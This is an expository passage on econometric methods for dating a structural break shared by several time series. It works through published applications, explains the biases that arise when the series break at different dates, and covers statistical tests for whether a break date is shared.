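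The programs in Estima's *Bai Lumsdaine Stock REStud 1998* replicate the European example. They date a break in each country alone, in each pair and in all three together. Each model predicts a country's growth from its past growth, and the joint models also use past growth in the other countries they cover. The programs choose the number of past values and the break date together, using an information criterion that penalises extra coefficients.

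The three-country model allows only its intercepts to change at the break. With one past value of each series, it has three intercepts and nine other coefficients. The original method can let all twelve change, but TomDoan warns in *Bai, Lumsdaine, Stock (1998) VAR Breaks* that this probably allows too much freedom to be useful.

The published European break dates differ by one period from those that Estima computes, because of a programming error in the original work. The convention for naming a break date can also shift it by one period, since Estima reports the first period of the new regime instead of the last period of the old one. A one-period shift hardly matters when the interval extends 11 periods on either side of the estimate, but it moves the estimate to the edge of an interval that extends only one.

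### The opening of emerging stock markets

A developing country may open its stock market to foreign investors by law without attracting much foreign money. Bekaert, Harvey and Lumsdaine (2002), in *Dating the Integration of World Equity Markets*, therefore used financial data to estimate when such markets became integrated with the world market. They used the method of Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock to search for a common break in several series. According to the first version of the paper, these series included equity returns and dividend yields.

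The estimated break dates were precise and usually later than the official reforms. This finding depends on the precision, because an interval several years wide would often include the reform date and leave no clear evidence of a delay. Bekaert and colleagues conclude that liberalisation, a change in the rules, is different from integration, a change in how the market behaves.

In a 2001 version of their paper, Bekaert and colleagues report that after the break, markets were on average larger and more liquid, and their returns were more volatile and more highly correlated with world returns. Credit ratings improved and dividend yields fell. The higher correlation with world returns fits well with integration. The fall in dividend yields is weaker support, because the search used dividend yields to find the break.

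The cause of the break is less certain than its date. Emerging economies often removed capital controls while also freeing trade, bringing down inflation and privatising large companies. A break some time after the official opening could reflect a delayed response from foreign investors or one of these other reforms.

### Stock markets and COVID-19

In *Structural Breaks in Interactive Effects Panels and the Stock Market Reaction*, Karavias, Narayan and Westerlund date a change in how stock returns in 61 countries responded to news about the pandemic. Their data cover 38 weeks, from 3 January to 25 September 2020, and they measure news by weekly changes in cases, deaths, government restrictions and economic support. They use averages across countries to remove common factors and also control for shared influences such as world stock returns and US interest rates.

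The estimated break date is the week ending 5 April, with a 95% interval of one week either side. Three versions of the model, each with a different index of government policy, give the same date and interval. Before the break, weekly returns were about 0.8 percentage points lower for each ten-point rise in a 100-point index of restrictions. After the break, the effect was close to zero.

This is the shortest interval the method can produce, because the formula rounds the distance on each side down to whole weeks and then adds one. The distance before rounding must have been less than one week. If all 61 countries were equally informative, the theoretical distance for a single country could be anything up to 61 weeks, which is longer than the record. The study gives no intervals for individual countries, so it is unknown how much pooling actually narrowed the interval.

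Karavias, Narayan and Westerlund suggest that central banks caused the break by announcing large bond purchases. The US Federal Reserve announced purchases of $700 billion on 16 March, the European Central Bank followed on 18 March, and the Bank of England and the Reserve Bank of Australia on 19 March. Most central banks in emerging economies announced theirs in the last ten days of the month. Earlier studies had split their samples at the dates of major events, and none of those dates matches the estimated break.

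The timing fits the explanation only loosely. The break date in this model is the last week of the old regime, so the new one began in the week of 6 April, three weeks after the Federal Reserve's announcement. The interval also includes a start one week earlier or later. US share prices had been recovering since 24 March. Markets may have taken time to stop reacting to pandemic news, but the dates alone are not enough to separate the effect of the bond purchases from that of other events in those weeks, and the paper presents its explanation as speculation.

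### US output and consumption

Eo and Morley provide the clearest comparison between separate and joint estimates. They use quarterly US data on gross domestic product and on consumption of nondurable goods and services, from 1947 to early 2012. The sets in the table come from inverting the likelihood-ratio test.

| Model | Estimated breaks | 95% set for the fall in output volatility in the 1980s |
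|---|---|---|
| Output alone | 1983Q2 | 1981Q4 to 1986Q1 (18 quarters) |
| Consumption alone | 1958Q3, 1993Q3 | No break in the 1980s |
| Output and consumption together | 1961Q3, 1972Q4, 1982Q4, 1996Q1 | 8 quarters |

The break in the 1980s is the start of the Great Moderation, a period of much steadier output growth. In the model of output alone, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 4.5 to 2.2 percentage points at an annual rate. The plug-in interval for this break runs from 1969Q1 to 1984Q1 and is more than three times as long as the likelihood-ratio set.

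The joint model assumes that output and consumption grow at the same rate in the long run. It predicts the growth of each from the past growth of both and from the ratio of consumption to output. Eo and Morley take the shorter set as evidence that volatility fell abruptly. However, the model allows only abrupt breaks, so it would also assign a date to a gradual decline.

The joint model also finds a break in 1972Q4 that neither series shows alone. Long-run annual growth falls by 1.4 percentage points, which matches the productivity slowdown that many economists place in the early 1970s. The evidence for this break is weaker than its short confidence set suggests. At the 5% significance level, the joint model has only three breaks, none in the 1970s. The 1972Q4 break appears as a fourth at the 10% level.

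The set is short partly because the search requires each regime to last at least 15% of the record, or about 39 quarters. With neighbouring breaks in 1961Q3 and 1982Q4, this leaves only about two years of possible dates for the break between them. Eo and Morley acknowledge that the sets for the first two breaks cover all or nearly all of the permitted dates. Lowering the minimum to 10% leaves the sets for the last two breaks unchanged, so the 8-quarter set does not have this problem.

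Joint estimation can also change what a date refers to. The last break in consumption alone is in 1993Q3, but the last joint break is in 1996Q1. Eo and Morley suggest that the date moved because the long-run ratio of consumption to output also changed, and this change is easy to see in 1996. The joint model also estimates that long-run growth fell by 1.3 percentage points at that date. But the final regime includes the 2008–09 recession, which lowers its average growth, so the estimated fall need not mean that growth slowed in 1996.

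### How the narrowing compares with theory

Pooling two independent series with equal jumps should halve the confidence interval for the break date. Eo and Morley confirm this in simulations of two series over 300 periods, with jumps of one standard deviation. The table gives the average length of the 95% likelihood-ratio set, in periods.

| Correlation between the series' noise | Only one series jumps | Both series jump |
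|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 14.4 | 5.9 |
| 0 | 16.2 | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 14.8 | 10.5 |

With uncorrelated noise, a jump in the second series halved the average length of the sets from 16.2 to 8.1 periods. Both lengths were about 30% above the values from the large-sample formula, but their ratio was as predicted. A noise correlation of 0.3 reduced the gain when both series jumped in the same direction, also as predicted. The sets contained the true date in 97% to 99% of samples.

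The fall from 18 quarters to 8 in the US data looks like the same halving, but consumption was much less informative than output about this break. The information from a change in volatility grows roughly with the square of the change in the logarithm of the noise variance. Eo and Morley's estimates give these values:

| Series and model | Noise before the break | Noise after the break | Squared change in log variance |
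|---|---|---|---|
| Output, estimated alone | 4.49 | 2.20 | 2.0 |
| Output, joint model | 3.71 | 1.50 | 3.3 |
| Consumption, joint model | 1.67 | 1.27 | 0.3 |

The fall in output volatility is sharper in the joint model, which has more regimes and uses past consumption to help predict output. If the length of the set is inversely proportional to the information, this sharper fall alone would shorten the set from 18 quarters to about 11. The fall in consumption volatility would remove only about one more quarter.

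This calculation is rough because it uses a formula meant for small changes and leaves out changes in growth and in the relationship between the two series. It still suggests that most of the narrowing came from a better model of output, and little from adding a second series with an equally clear break. Eo and Morley credit both the structure of the model and the additional data. To isolate the gain from pooling, a researcher would have to compare models with the same regimes and predictors.

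### Why real examples cannot confirm the dates

Unlike in a simulation, nobody knows the true date in these applications, so a short interval could be wrong without anyone noticing.

Matching the estimated date to an event is a weak check on its accuracy when the researcher looks for the event afterwards. Almost every week of March and April 2020 had several important events, so any three-week interval in that period would have contained a possible cause. In the emerging markets, an estimate close to the official reform would have suggested that the reform worked immediately, while a later one suggests that integration took time. Either result has a reasonable explanation, so neither is strong evidence that the date is accurate.

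The choice of series can also make a common break look more convincing than it is. Suppose 20 unrelated series each break once, at a random time in a 25-year record. In about half of such cases, the three closest breaks fall within roughly five months of one another. A researcher who noticed those three series and pooled them could get a narrow confidence interval for the date of a shared event that never happened. Bai's formula does not account for this search through the data.

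The risk is smaller when the researcher has a reason to choose the series before looking at their breaks. Growth theory gives a reason to pool US output, consumption and investment, and the COVID-19 study covers a broad set of countries. But Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock; Eo and Morley; and Karavias, Narayan and Westerlund all used their examples to introduce new methods, and such examples may show better results than pooling usually gives.

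## What goes wrong if the series break at different dates?

A pooled search returns a single date even if the series broke at different dates. If the breaks were jumps, it tends to return the date of one series and miss the others. If they were kinks, it usually returns a date in between, when perhaps no series changed. The confidence interval does not reflect either error, because its formula assumes a shared date.

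Jiang and Kurozumi (2021), in *A new test for common breaks in heterogeneous panel data models*, study two groups of series that break at well-separated dates. In a large panel, the pooled estimate lies between the two true dates or close to one of them, and its exact position depends on the type of break.

### Jumps: the pooled date belongs to one series

Suppose two series of T = 100 periods have the same noise and the same jump δ, but one jumps after period 40 and the other after period 60. The best-fitting common date is the k that maximizes the explained sum of squares, k(T−k)/T × (average after − average before)², added up over both series.

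If we ignore noise for now, a split at date 40 explains (40 × 60/100)δ² = 24δ² in the first series. The second series stays at its old level for 20 observations after that date, so its averages before and after the split differ by only 2δ/3, and the split explains 10.7δ². The total is 34.7δ² and, by symmetry, the same at date 60. A split at date 50 puts ten observations from each series on the wrong side, so the averages differ by 0.8δ in both series and the total is only 32δ².

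The table also gives the explained sum as a share of the sum that separate break dates would explain. The last column repeats the calculation for two series whose slopes change by equal amounts, one after period 40 and the other after period 60.

| Candidate date | Two jumps: explained sum | Two jumps: share | Two kinks: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22.3δ² | 46% | 71% |
| 40 | **34.7δ²** | **72%** | 86% |
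| 45 | 32.6δ² | 68% | 90% |
| 50 | 32.0δ² | 67% | **91%** |
| 55 | 32.6δ² | 68% | 90% |
| 60 | **34.7δ²** | **72%** | 86% |
| 70 | 22.3δ² | 46% | 71% |

When the series jump, the midpoint fits worse than any other date between the two breaks. If a series jumps after period a, its explained sum at a later candidate date k is δ²a²(1/k − 1/T), which falls steeply just after the true date and then flattens out. Moving the candidate from 40 to 41 therefore lowers the first series' explained sum by 0.98δ² but raises the second's by only 0.45δ². Both sums are convex in k between 40 and 60, so their total is also convex and is highest at one of the two ends. The same argument works for any number of series that each jump once, so without noise the best-fitting date is always one of the true dates.

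With noise, the estimate can still land in between, because the dip in the middle is shallow. Date 50 fits better than date 40 in 36% of samples if the jumps are one standard deviation, and in 14% if they are three. A longer record also deepens the dip, provided the breaks stay 40% and 60% of the way through. With 1,000 periods, the figure for jumps of one standard deviation falls from 36% to 12%.

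When the series differ, the date of the larger, less noisy break usually fits better. With weighted residuals, each series influences the estimate in proportion to δᵢ²/σᵢ². Suppose the series that breaks at 40 jumps by one standard deviation and the series that breaks at 60 jumps by 1.5. Date 40 then fits better than date 60 in 10% of samples. If the second jump is two standard deviations, this happens in fewer than 1%. The number of series also matters, so three series that jump at 40 outweigh two equally informative ones that jump at 60.

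Adding a series that breaks at a different date can narrow the confidence interval. Suppose both jumps are 2σ, the second series breaks at 60, and the pooled estimate is 40. The measured jump in the second series is then two thirds of its true size, and the 20 misplaced observations raise its apparent noise variance by 53%. Bai's 95% interval nevertheless extends 2.2 periods on either side of 40 before rounding, compared with 2.75 for the first series alone.

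### Kinks: the pooled date falls in between

With kinks at the same two dates, 40 and 60, the pooled fit is best at 50. The loss of fit from a misplaced kink grows roughly with the square of the distance, so missing both kinks by ten periods gives a loss of 10² + 10² = 200 units, while hitting one and missing the other by 20 gives 400. For jumps, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the distance, so the two options lose about the same (10 + 10 against 0 + 20), and a slight convexity in the fit makes either break date better than the midpoint.

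When the kinks are close together, the pooled date is roughly the average of the true dates, weighted by δᵢ²/σᵢ², because a weighted average minimises the weighted sum of squared distances. Suppose two equally noisy series kink after periods 45 and 55, and the first slope change is twice as large as the second. The first series then has four times the weight, and the pooled date is about (4 × 45 + 55)/5 = 47. Neither series changed in period 47, so an event then that seems to explain the break would be a coincidence.

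The approximation fails when the kinks are far apart. With equal kinks at 20 and 80, the best fit is at about 22 or 78, so the pooled date is again close to one series' break and far from the other's.

### Does the pooled date estimate the average date?

When each series has its own break date, the common-break method does not always estimate the mean of those dates, although Bai suggests it can be seen that way. In the example with jumps at 40 and 60, the mean is 50, but the pooled estimate is not 50. Adding more series does not help. With 1,000 series that jump at 40 and 1,000 that jump at 60, the pooled estimate will almost certainly be close to either 40 or 60.

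For jumps, the pooled date is closer to a median of the true dates than to a mean, because the loss grows with the distance from each true date, not its square. The weighted median minimizes the weighted sum of these distances. For example, if three series have equal jumps of size δ at 40, 42 and 70, the explained sum is 53.0δ² at the median, 42, but only 41.7δ² at 51, the mean rounded to the nearest period.

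Bai's interpretation works if there are many series and their dates are spread symmetrically around a single peak, because the mean and median are then the same. It also works for kinks that are close together, as long as the series with large, clean breaks did not tend to break earlier or later than the rest. Otherwise the weights shift the pooled date away from the plain mean.

### Why the interval is too short

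Even when the pooled date does estimate a mean date, the usual formula overstates its precision. Suppose the separately estimated date of each series has a standard deviation of s around that series' true date, and the true dates themselves scatter around a mean date with standard deviation τ. If the series are independent and equally informative, the pooled estimate of the mean date has standard deviation

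√((s² + τ²)/N).

The common-break formula leaves out τ and gives a standard error of s/√N. With four series, s = 5 months and τ = 6 months, the correct standard error is 3.9 months, but the formula gives 2.5. The nominal 95% interval then contains the mean break date only 79% of the time.

The figure of 2.5 months is correct only for the average break date of these four series. It is too small for the mean break date of the population they come from, and it is of little use for judging when any one series broke. The next table shows the effect of adding more series, again with s = 5 and τ = 6. The fourth column is the standard deviation of the gap between the pooled date and the true break date of one of the pooled series.

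| Number of series | Common-break formula, months | Correct figure for the mean date, months | Gap to one series' own date, months | Chance that the nominal 95% interval contains that series' date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 95% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 60% |
| 16 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 13% |

Adding series narrows the interval but does not bring the pooled date closer to the break date of a given series. With four series, the gap of 5.8 months is larger than the 5-month error of the series' own estimate. In general, the pooled date is closer to a particular series' break date than that series' own estimate only if the spread of the true dates, τ, is smaller than the error of a separate estimate, s. Pooling can therefore be worthwhile even if the dates differ a little, provided that the errors of the separate estimates are much larger than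 that spread.

For jumps, the formula can be even further off, because it assumes that the error shrinks with N instead of √N. For 16 series with jumps of 2σ and break dates normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 periods, Bai's formula gives a 95% interval of 0.2 periods on either side, which rounds up to one. But the median of 16 such dates has a standard deviation of about 1.9 periods even without noise in the data.

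### Estimating the distribution of break dates

A researcher can estimate how the break dates are distributed instead of assuming one date for every series. Joseph and Wolfson (1993), in *Maximum likelihood estimation in the multi-path change-point problem*, assume that each series has its own break date, drawn at random from an unknown distribution. In their basic model, the observations are counts, and every series has the same mean before its break and the same new mean after it.

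They estimate the two means and the distribution with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

1. Given the current estimates, compute for each series the probability that it broke at each possible date.
2. Average these probabilities across the series to update the distribution of dates. Then re-estimate the two means, weighting every observation by the probability that it came before or after the break.

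The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Joseph and Wolfson prove that the estimated distribution approaches the true one as the number of series grows, even if each series is short, but the break date of any one series remains uncertain.

The method needs many series to estimate accurately what share of them break at each date. Joseph and Wolfson simulated series of 40 periods in which the mean count rose from 3 to 5, a jump of one standard deviation. In one design, the breaks were equally likely to fall in any of ten periods, so about a tenth of the series broke at each date. With ten series, the largest error in the estimated share for any one date averaged 0.33, more than three times the typical share. It fell to 0.14 with 100 series and 0.08 with 500. Even with ten series, the estimates tended to be off by only one or two periods.

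Joseph and Wolfson's analysis of road deaths shows how much the results depend on the other assumptions. In 1987, the US Congress allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways above 55 miles per hour, and 38 states did so that spring or summer. Joseph and Wolfson used monthly deaths in 48 states from April 1985 to April 1989 to estimate when the death rate changed. Their first model put nearly all the breaks at the very beginning or end of the record because it required all states to have the same two death rates, and the differences between states were much larger than the changes within them.

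With separate rates for each state, 69% of the estimated distribution fell around the months after the limit was lifted, and the death rate rose in 35 of the 48 states. But the proof of consistency no longer applies to this version, and the model estimates a break in every series, including any that never changed.

### Sorting the series into groups

A less flexible approach is to let groups of series share their break dates. Okui and Wang (2021), in *Heterogeneous structural breaks in panel data models*, allow the number, timing and size of the breaks to differ between groups. Their method estimates the groups and the breaks together by combining a technique for sorting series into groups with the kind of penalty on changes that Qian and Su use to find common breaks. Okui and Wang show that it identifies the groups consistently and apply it to the relationship between income and democracy.

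If the series are grouped correctly, each group keeps the gain from pooling its members. But Jiang and Kurozumi note that grouping methods rely on prior information about the number of groups and on well-chosen starting values. The series in a group must also have the same regression coefficients, which Bai's model does not require.

Splitting a small number of series into groups leaves few to pool in each group and carries a real risk of finding groups that don't exist. Suppose four series kinked in the same month, and their separately estimated dates have a standard deviation of 5 months. The average of the two earliest estimates will typically be 6.6 months before the average of the two latest. A researcher who splits the series this way would report two breaks about half a year apart, although there was only one.

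### Breaks that are close together and in a known order

Sometimes theory indicates which series should change first. If the second break follows after a gap that is negligible compared with the length of the record, Qu and Perron call the two breaks locally ordered. They estimate both dates jointly and require the estimates to respect the order. Li (2013), in *Inference methods for locally ordered and common breaks in multiple regressions*, extends their theory from stationary explanatory variables to trends and random walks.

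Li compared joint and separate intervals in simulations with 200 periods. The effect of an explanatory variable changed after period 80 in one series and after period 95 in the other.

| Method | 95% interval, first break | 95% interval, second break |
|---|---|---|
| Each series separately | 70 to 89 | 88 to 101 |
| Jointly, uncorrelated errors | 71 to 82 | 92 to 101 |
| Jointly, error correlation of 0.3 | 71 to 85 | 89 to 102 |

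The joint intervals are shorter mainly at the late end of the first interval and the early end of the second. When the errors are uncorrelated, the two dates in Li's theory are linked only by their order, which rules out the second series breaking before the first. The benefit was smaller with correlated errors, and the joint interval for the second break was no shorter than the separate one.

If the researcher assumes the wrong order for the breaks, the search excludes the true pair of dates. For kinks, there is also less to gain from estimating the dates jointly. Li shows that if the errors are uncorrelated, the two estimated dates have the same large-sample distribution as separate estimates. In simulations of 100 periods with kinks after periods 45 and 50 and strongly correlated errors, confidence intervals with nominal 95% coverage had actual coverage of 81% to 88%.

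### Drawing the dates towards each other

Partial pooling is a compromise between one shared date and separate dates. It moves each estimated date partway towards the average, and moves it further if the separate estimates are imprecise or the true dates are similar. If the estimation errors and the true dates are both normally distributed, with variances s² and τ², each series' own estimate gets a weight of τ²/(s² + τ²) and the average gets the rest.

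With s = 5 and τ = 6, the weight on the series' own estimate is 36/61, or 59%. Suppose the separate estimates for four series are months 40, 46, 50 and 60, which average 49. Partial pooling changes them to about 43.7, 47.2, 49.6 and 55.5. The standard deviation of the error falls modestly, from 5 months to 4.2, and each series still has its own estimated date. Full pooling is the special case in which τ is zero.

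In practice, the researcher has to estimate τ, and four series contain little information about it. Even if τ is 6 months, there is a 25% chance that the four estimates will be no more spread out than expected from estimation error alone. The data would then suggest full pooling. A Bayesian analysis can average over plausible values of τ instead of picking one, but with so few series, the result depends heavily on which values the researcher considered plausible beforehand.

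*Analysis of panel data with change-points* (Joseph, Wolfson and colleagues, 1997) develops a Bayesian model that does not require break dates to be normally distributed. Each series has its own levels before and after the break, and all series draw their break dates from one unknown distribution, which includes the possibility of no break. The probability that a series broke at date t is proportional to how well a break at t fits that series, multiplied by how common breaks at t are in the panel. If dates 10 and 14 fit a series equally well, but breaks at date 10 are three times as common, the series is three times as likely to have broken at date 10 as at date 14.

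Joseph and colleagues deliberately draw together only the dates, not the levels. Pulling different people's levels towards a common average could hide changes within each person that are small compared with the differences between people.

Joseph and colleagues applied the model to a trial of calcium supplements, with 37 men taking calcium and 38 a placebo. The original analysis had found that calcium lowered average blood pressure by 2 to 3 mm Hg, less than the 5 mm Hg that doctors usually consider meaningful. But that average covered everyone from the start of treatment, so it mixed men who responded at once with men who responded late or not at all. When Joseph and colleagues let the dates differ, they estimated that blood pressure changed in 29% of the calcium group and 13% of the placebo group. Nearly all the changes in the calcium group were decreases, and close to half of them were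 large enough to matter clinically.

As with τ, the prior assumptions matter more when there are fewer series. In another application, Joseph and colleagues studied how often 285 people visited a doctor before and after foam insulation was installed in their homes. Their prior for the distribution of dates had the weight of five additional people, so it supplied 1.7% of the information about that distribution. With four series, the same prior would supply 56%.

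## Can the data show whether the date is shared?

Data can show that two series broke at different dates, but only if the dates are far apart compared with the errors in estimating them. If each estimated date has a standard error of four months, the true gap must be about 16 months for the usual test to detect it in four samples out of five. Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that the series broke together.

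### Comparing one date with separate dates

The tests compare the best fit using one shared date to the best fit using a separate date for each series. Separate dates always fit at least as well. For the rising and falling series used earlier, the smallest pooled sum of squared residuals with a shared date is 13.75, at date 4. Letting the rising series break at date 5 and the falling series at date 3 lowers the sum to 4.80 + 3.47 = 8.27, even though both series actually broke after the fourth period. A test therefore has to determine whether the improvement is larger than noise would normally produce if the date were shared.

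A test's size is how often it rejects a shared date when the series broke at the same time, and its power is how often it rejects it when they did not. A test at the 5% level should have a size of 5%.

### A likelihood-ratio test for systems of equations

In *Testing for Common Breaks in a Multiple Equations System*, Oka and Perron (2017) developed a test for a shared break date in a small number of equations. The null hypothesis is that certain coefficients, in one equation or several, changed at the same date. The alternative is that at least two of them changed at different dates, which may be close together. The statistic is twice the difference between the highest log-likelihood with separate dates and the highest with a shared date.

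In large samples, this likelihood-ratio statistic behaves like the difference between two maxima of a random process, one over all combinations of dates and one over shared dates only. Its distribution depends on the break sizes and the covariance matrix, and no formula for it is available. The published chi-square tables that give critical values for many likelihood-ratio statistics therefore do not apply. Instead, the researcher estimates the break sizes and covariance matrix, simulates the process thousands of times, finds both maxima each time, and uses the 95th percentile of the differences as the critical value. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of shared breaks under test, so Oka and Perron also offer a faster approximate search.

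They tried the test on two simulated series of 100 periods. When both series jumped after period 50, the 5% test rejected the shared date in 3% to 6% of samples if the series had little or moderate autocorrelation, and in up to 11% if autocorrelation was strong and the jumps were small. The next table shows the test's power when the series had no autocorrelation and one jumped after period 35 and the other after period 50.

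| Jumps in the two series, in standard deviations | Power, uncorrelated errors | Power, error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 5% | 11% |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 23% | 30% |
| 1 and 1 | 55% | 73% |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 93% | 98% |

When the two jumps were small and the errors uncorrelated, the test rejected a false shared date no more often than it should reject a true one. Positive correlation between the errors helps because only one series has jumped between periods 35 and 50, so the other can be used to remove some of the shared noise.

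### Inflation in durables, nondurables and services

Oka and Perron applied the test to US inflation from 1984 to 2002. Clark had earlier found that inflation in many categories looks much less persistent once the model allows for a shift in its mean. Clark assumed that this shift came in the first quarter of 1993 in every category. Oka and Perron estimated a single break date for durables, nondurables and services, the first quarter of 1992, and then tested whether the three series shared it.

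| Series assumed to share a date | Test statistic | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Durables and nondurables | 9.7 | 3.5 |
| Durables and services | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Nondurables and services | 0.7 | 2.5 |

The test rejects every combination that includes durables. The first statistic is smaller than the second, which would be impossible with exact maximisation because the first imposes the same restriction and one more. The calculations must therefore be approximate, but the statistics exceed their critical values by a wide margin.

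When durables have their own break date, the estimate is 1995Q1, with a 95% interval from 1994Q2 to 1995Q4. The other two series keep the shared date of 1992Q1, with an interval from 1991Q3 to 1992Q3. The separate date for durables also changes the result that interested Clark. The persistence of durables inflation, measured by the sum of the coefficients on its past values, falls from 0.81 with the shared date to 0.32 with the separate one.

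### A test for kinks

Oka and Perron's test does not cover kinks, where the trends before and after the break must meet. Li proposed a likelihood-ratio test for one shared kink in two series, and Kim and colleagues developed a more general set of tests in their study of global temperatures. These tests are simpler than those for jumps because estimated kink dates are approximately normally distributed.

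The Wald test for two series uses the difference between their estimated dates:

W = (date 1 − date 2)² / variance of the difference.

If the series broke together, W has approximately a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so the 5% critical value is 3.84. In the monthly example, each estimated date has a standard deviation of 4 months. If the errors are independent, the variance of the difference is 16 + 16 = 32. Estimates ten months apart give W = 100/32 = 3.1, which is below 3.84, so we cannot reject a shared date at the 5% level.

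The likelihood-ratio statistic has the same chi-square limit, but only if the errors are uncorrelated over time. Otherwise the estimated dates vary more than the test assumes, and the test rejects a shared date too often. The Wald test allows for autocorrelation by using long-run variances, but these are hard to estimate from short records.

Kim and colleagues therefore recommend a bootstrap. The researcher estimates the trends with a shared break date, then fits a model in which each period's residuals depend on those of the previous period. The researcher uses this model to generate artificial samples with a shared break. The p-value is the fraction of these samples with a statistic at least as large as the one from the real data.

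They checked the tests on 1,000 simulated samples, each containing two 100-period series with a kink after period 50. The table gives results for uncorrelated series with a long-run variance of 1, whose slopes change by 0.5 per period at the kink. The Wald test here uses break dates estimated from the two series as a system. Power is the chance of rejecting the false hypothesis that the breaks were five periods apart.

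| Correlation between neighbouring errors | Likelihood ratio: size without bootstrap | With bootstrap | Wald: size without bootstrap | With bootstrap | Wald: power with bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 5% | 8% | 4% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 6% | 15% | 4% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 7% | 21% | 5% | 92% |

The power is high because the breaks are large. A slope change of 0.5 is five times that of the monthly example, and the break date estimated from one series has a standard deviation of 0.8 periods. With a slope change of 0.1 and no autocorrelation, the normal approximation gives a power of only 14% for the same five-period gap.

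### Did temperatures and greenhouse gases change course together?

Kim and colleagues used the tests to compare temperatures with radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by influences such as greenhouse gases. Any two rising series are correlated, even if neither affects the other. A shared change of slope is less likely to be a coincidence, so it would be better evidence that forcing drives temperature.

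They used annual data from 1900 to 2014 for 11 global and hemispheric temperature series and two measures of forcing. One measure covers the main greenhouse gases, and the other adds influences such as ozone, aerosols and sunlight. Forcing began to rise faster in the 1960s and more slowly in the early 1990s. They studied 1900–1992 and 1963–2014 separately to reduce the number of breaks in each test.

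Slow natural swings in temperature make its kinks hard to date, so Kim and colleagues also analysed filtered series, with the estimated effects of two climate patterns removed, the Atlantic Multidecadal Oscillation and the North Atlantic Oscillation. The table compares greenhouse-gas forcing with three temperature series from the HadCRUT4 data set. The p-values come from the bootstrapped likelihood-ratio test.

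| Temperature series | Forcing date | Temperature date, unfiltered | p-value | Temperature date, filtered | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global, 1900–1992 | 1963 | 1985 | 0.11 | 1964 | 0.72 |
| Northern, 1900–1992 | 1963 | 1985 | 0.06 | 1965 | 0.56 |
| Southern, 1900–1992 | 1963 | 1976 | 0.21 | 1956 | 0.41 |
| Global, 1963–2014 | 1992 | 2007 | 0.64 | 1992 | 1.00 |
| Northern, 1963–2014 | 1992 | 1985 | 0.61 | 2007 | 0.37 |
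| Southern, 1963–2014 | 1992 | 2005 | 0.62 | 1991 | 0.88 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that temperatures and forcing share both breaks once the temperatures are filtered. The test does not reject a shared date for any pair of series, filtered or not. For the unfiltered series, this is weak evidence of a shared date, because the test does not reject one even when the break dates are 22 years apart. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the high level of noise in the temperatures.

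The evidence for a shared date depends almost entirely on the filter, because it rests on how close together the filtered dates are. Across all 11 series, filtering narrows the range of the first temperature break from 1905–1985 to 1954–1966. For the second break, eight of the 11 filtered dates are 1991 or 1992, but the others range from 1984 to 2007. Filtering out two Pacific climate patterns gave similar results, and choosing the time lags separately for each series moved the dates by at most two years. However, the Atlantic Multidecadal Oscillation index is itself based on sea temperatures, so it may contain part of the response to forcing. If it does, removing it also alters the trend.

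The result also depends on the test. For 1900–1992, the bootstrapped Wald test rejects a break date shared with greenhouse gases at the 5% level for four of the 11 filtered series, but rejects one shared with total forcing for none of them. It also rejects more often when global, northern and southern temperatures are tested together. The results are stronger evidence for breaks within about a decade of each other than for breaks in the same year.

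A shared date also requires both series to have a break. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues found clear evidence of a temperature break around 1960 in every filtered series. The evidence of a break in the 1990s was weaker for the northern hemisphere, with p-values between 0.14 and 0.21.

### A test for large panels

Jiang and Kurozumi designed a test for panels of many series. It splits every series at the pooled date. The residuals should show no pattern if the series broke together, but if some broke earlier or later, their residuals stay on one side of zero for long stretches. The test adds up the residuals of all the series from the first period onwards and rejects a shared date if the running total moves too far from zero.

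There were 50 series and 50 periods. Half the series broke after period 10 and half broke later. The coefficients changed by up to 0.5, and the errors had a long-run standard deviation of 1. The 5% test had the following power.

| Second break date | Gap, periods | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 7% |
| 15 | 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 10 | 70% |
| 25 | 15 | 89% |

The test is less likely to detect a different break date when few series have it. In simulations with break dates of 15 and 35, its power was 95% when the two groups were equal in size but 19% when one group had a tenth of the series. All the coefficients in these simulations changed in the same direction. Because the test adds residuals across series, upward and downward breaks can cancel and reduce its power.

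A rejection does not prove that the series broke at different dates, because the test can also reject when all the series share two breaks. It did so in 98% of simulated panels with two shared breaks, 50 series and 50 periods. Jiang and Kurozumi applied the test to monthly returns of US mutual funds from 2005 to 2011. It rejected a single shared break in nine of ten fund categories, but the dates estimated separately for several funds clustered around the same few dates, which suggests several shared breaks.

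From June 2008 to December 2011, the test did not reject a shared break at the 5% level in any fund category, and the estimated date was always December 2008. However, the theory requires independent errors and many more periods than series, and this period had 43 months, with up to 205 funds in a category.

### The smallest gap a test can detect

Pooling is most useful when the break date estimated from each series is imprecise, but tests for a shared date have little power in that case. Suppose again that the kink dates estimated from two independent series each have a standard deviation of 4 months. The difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of 4√2 ≈ 5.7 months, so the 5% test rejects a shared date only if the estimates are more than 1.96 × 4√2 ≈ 11.1 months apart.

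If the true gap is 11.1 months, the test detects it half the time. For 80% power, the gap must be (1.96 + 0.84) × 5.7 = 15.8 months, or about four times the standard deviation of a single date. A bootstrap corrects the test's false-positive rate but cannot raise its power to that level.

Pooling becomes a bad idea at much smaller gaps. The pooled date falls halfway between the two true dates, so with a gap of g months its typical error for either series is √(g²/4 + 8). This exceeds the 4-month error of a separate estimate once the gap is more than 5.7 months. With a gap of that size, the test rejects a shared date in only 17% of samples.

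If the slopes change by the same amount, positive correlation between the errors makes the test for a shared date more powerful. With a correlation of 0.8, the test detects a 7-month gap between the break dates with 80% power. But pooling two series with such strongly correlated errors hardly improves the estimate of the date.

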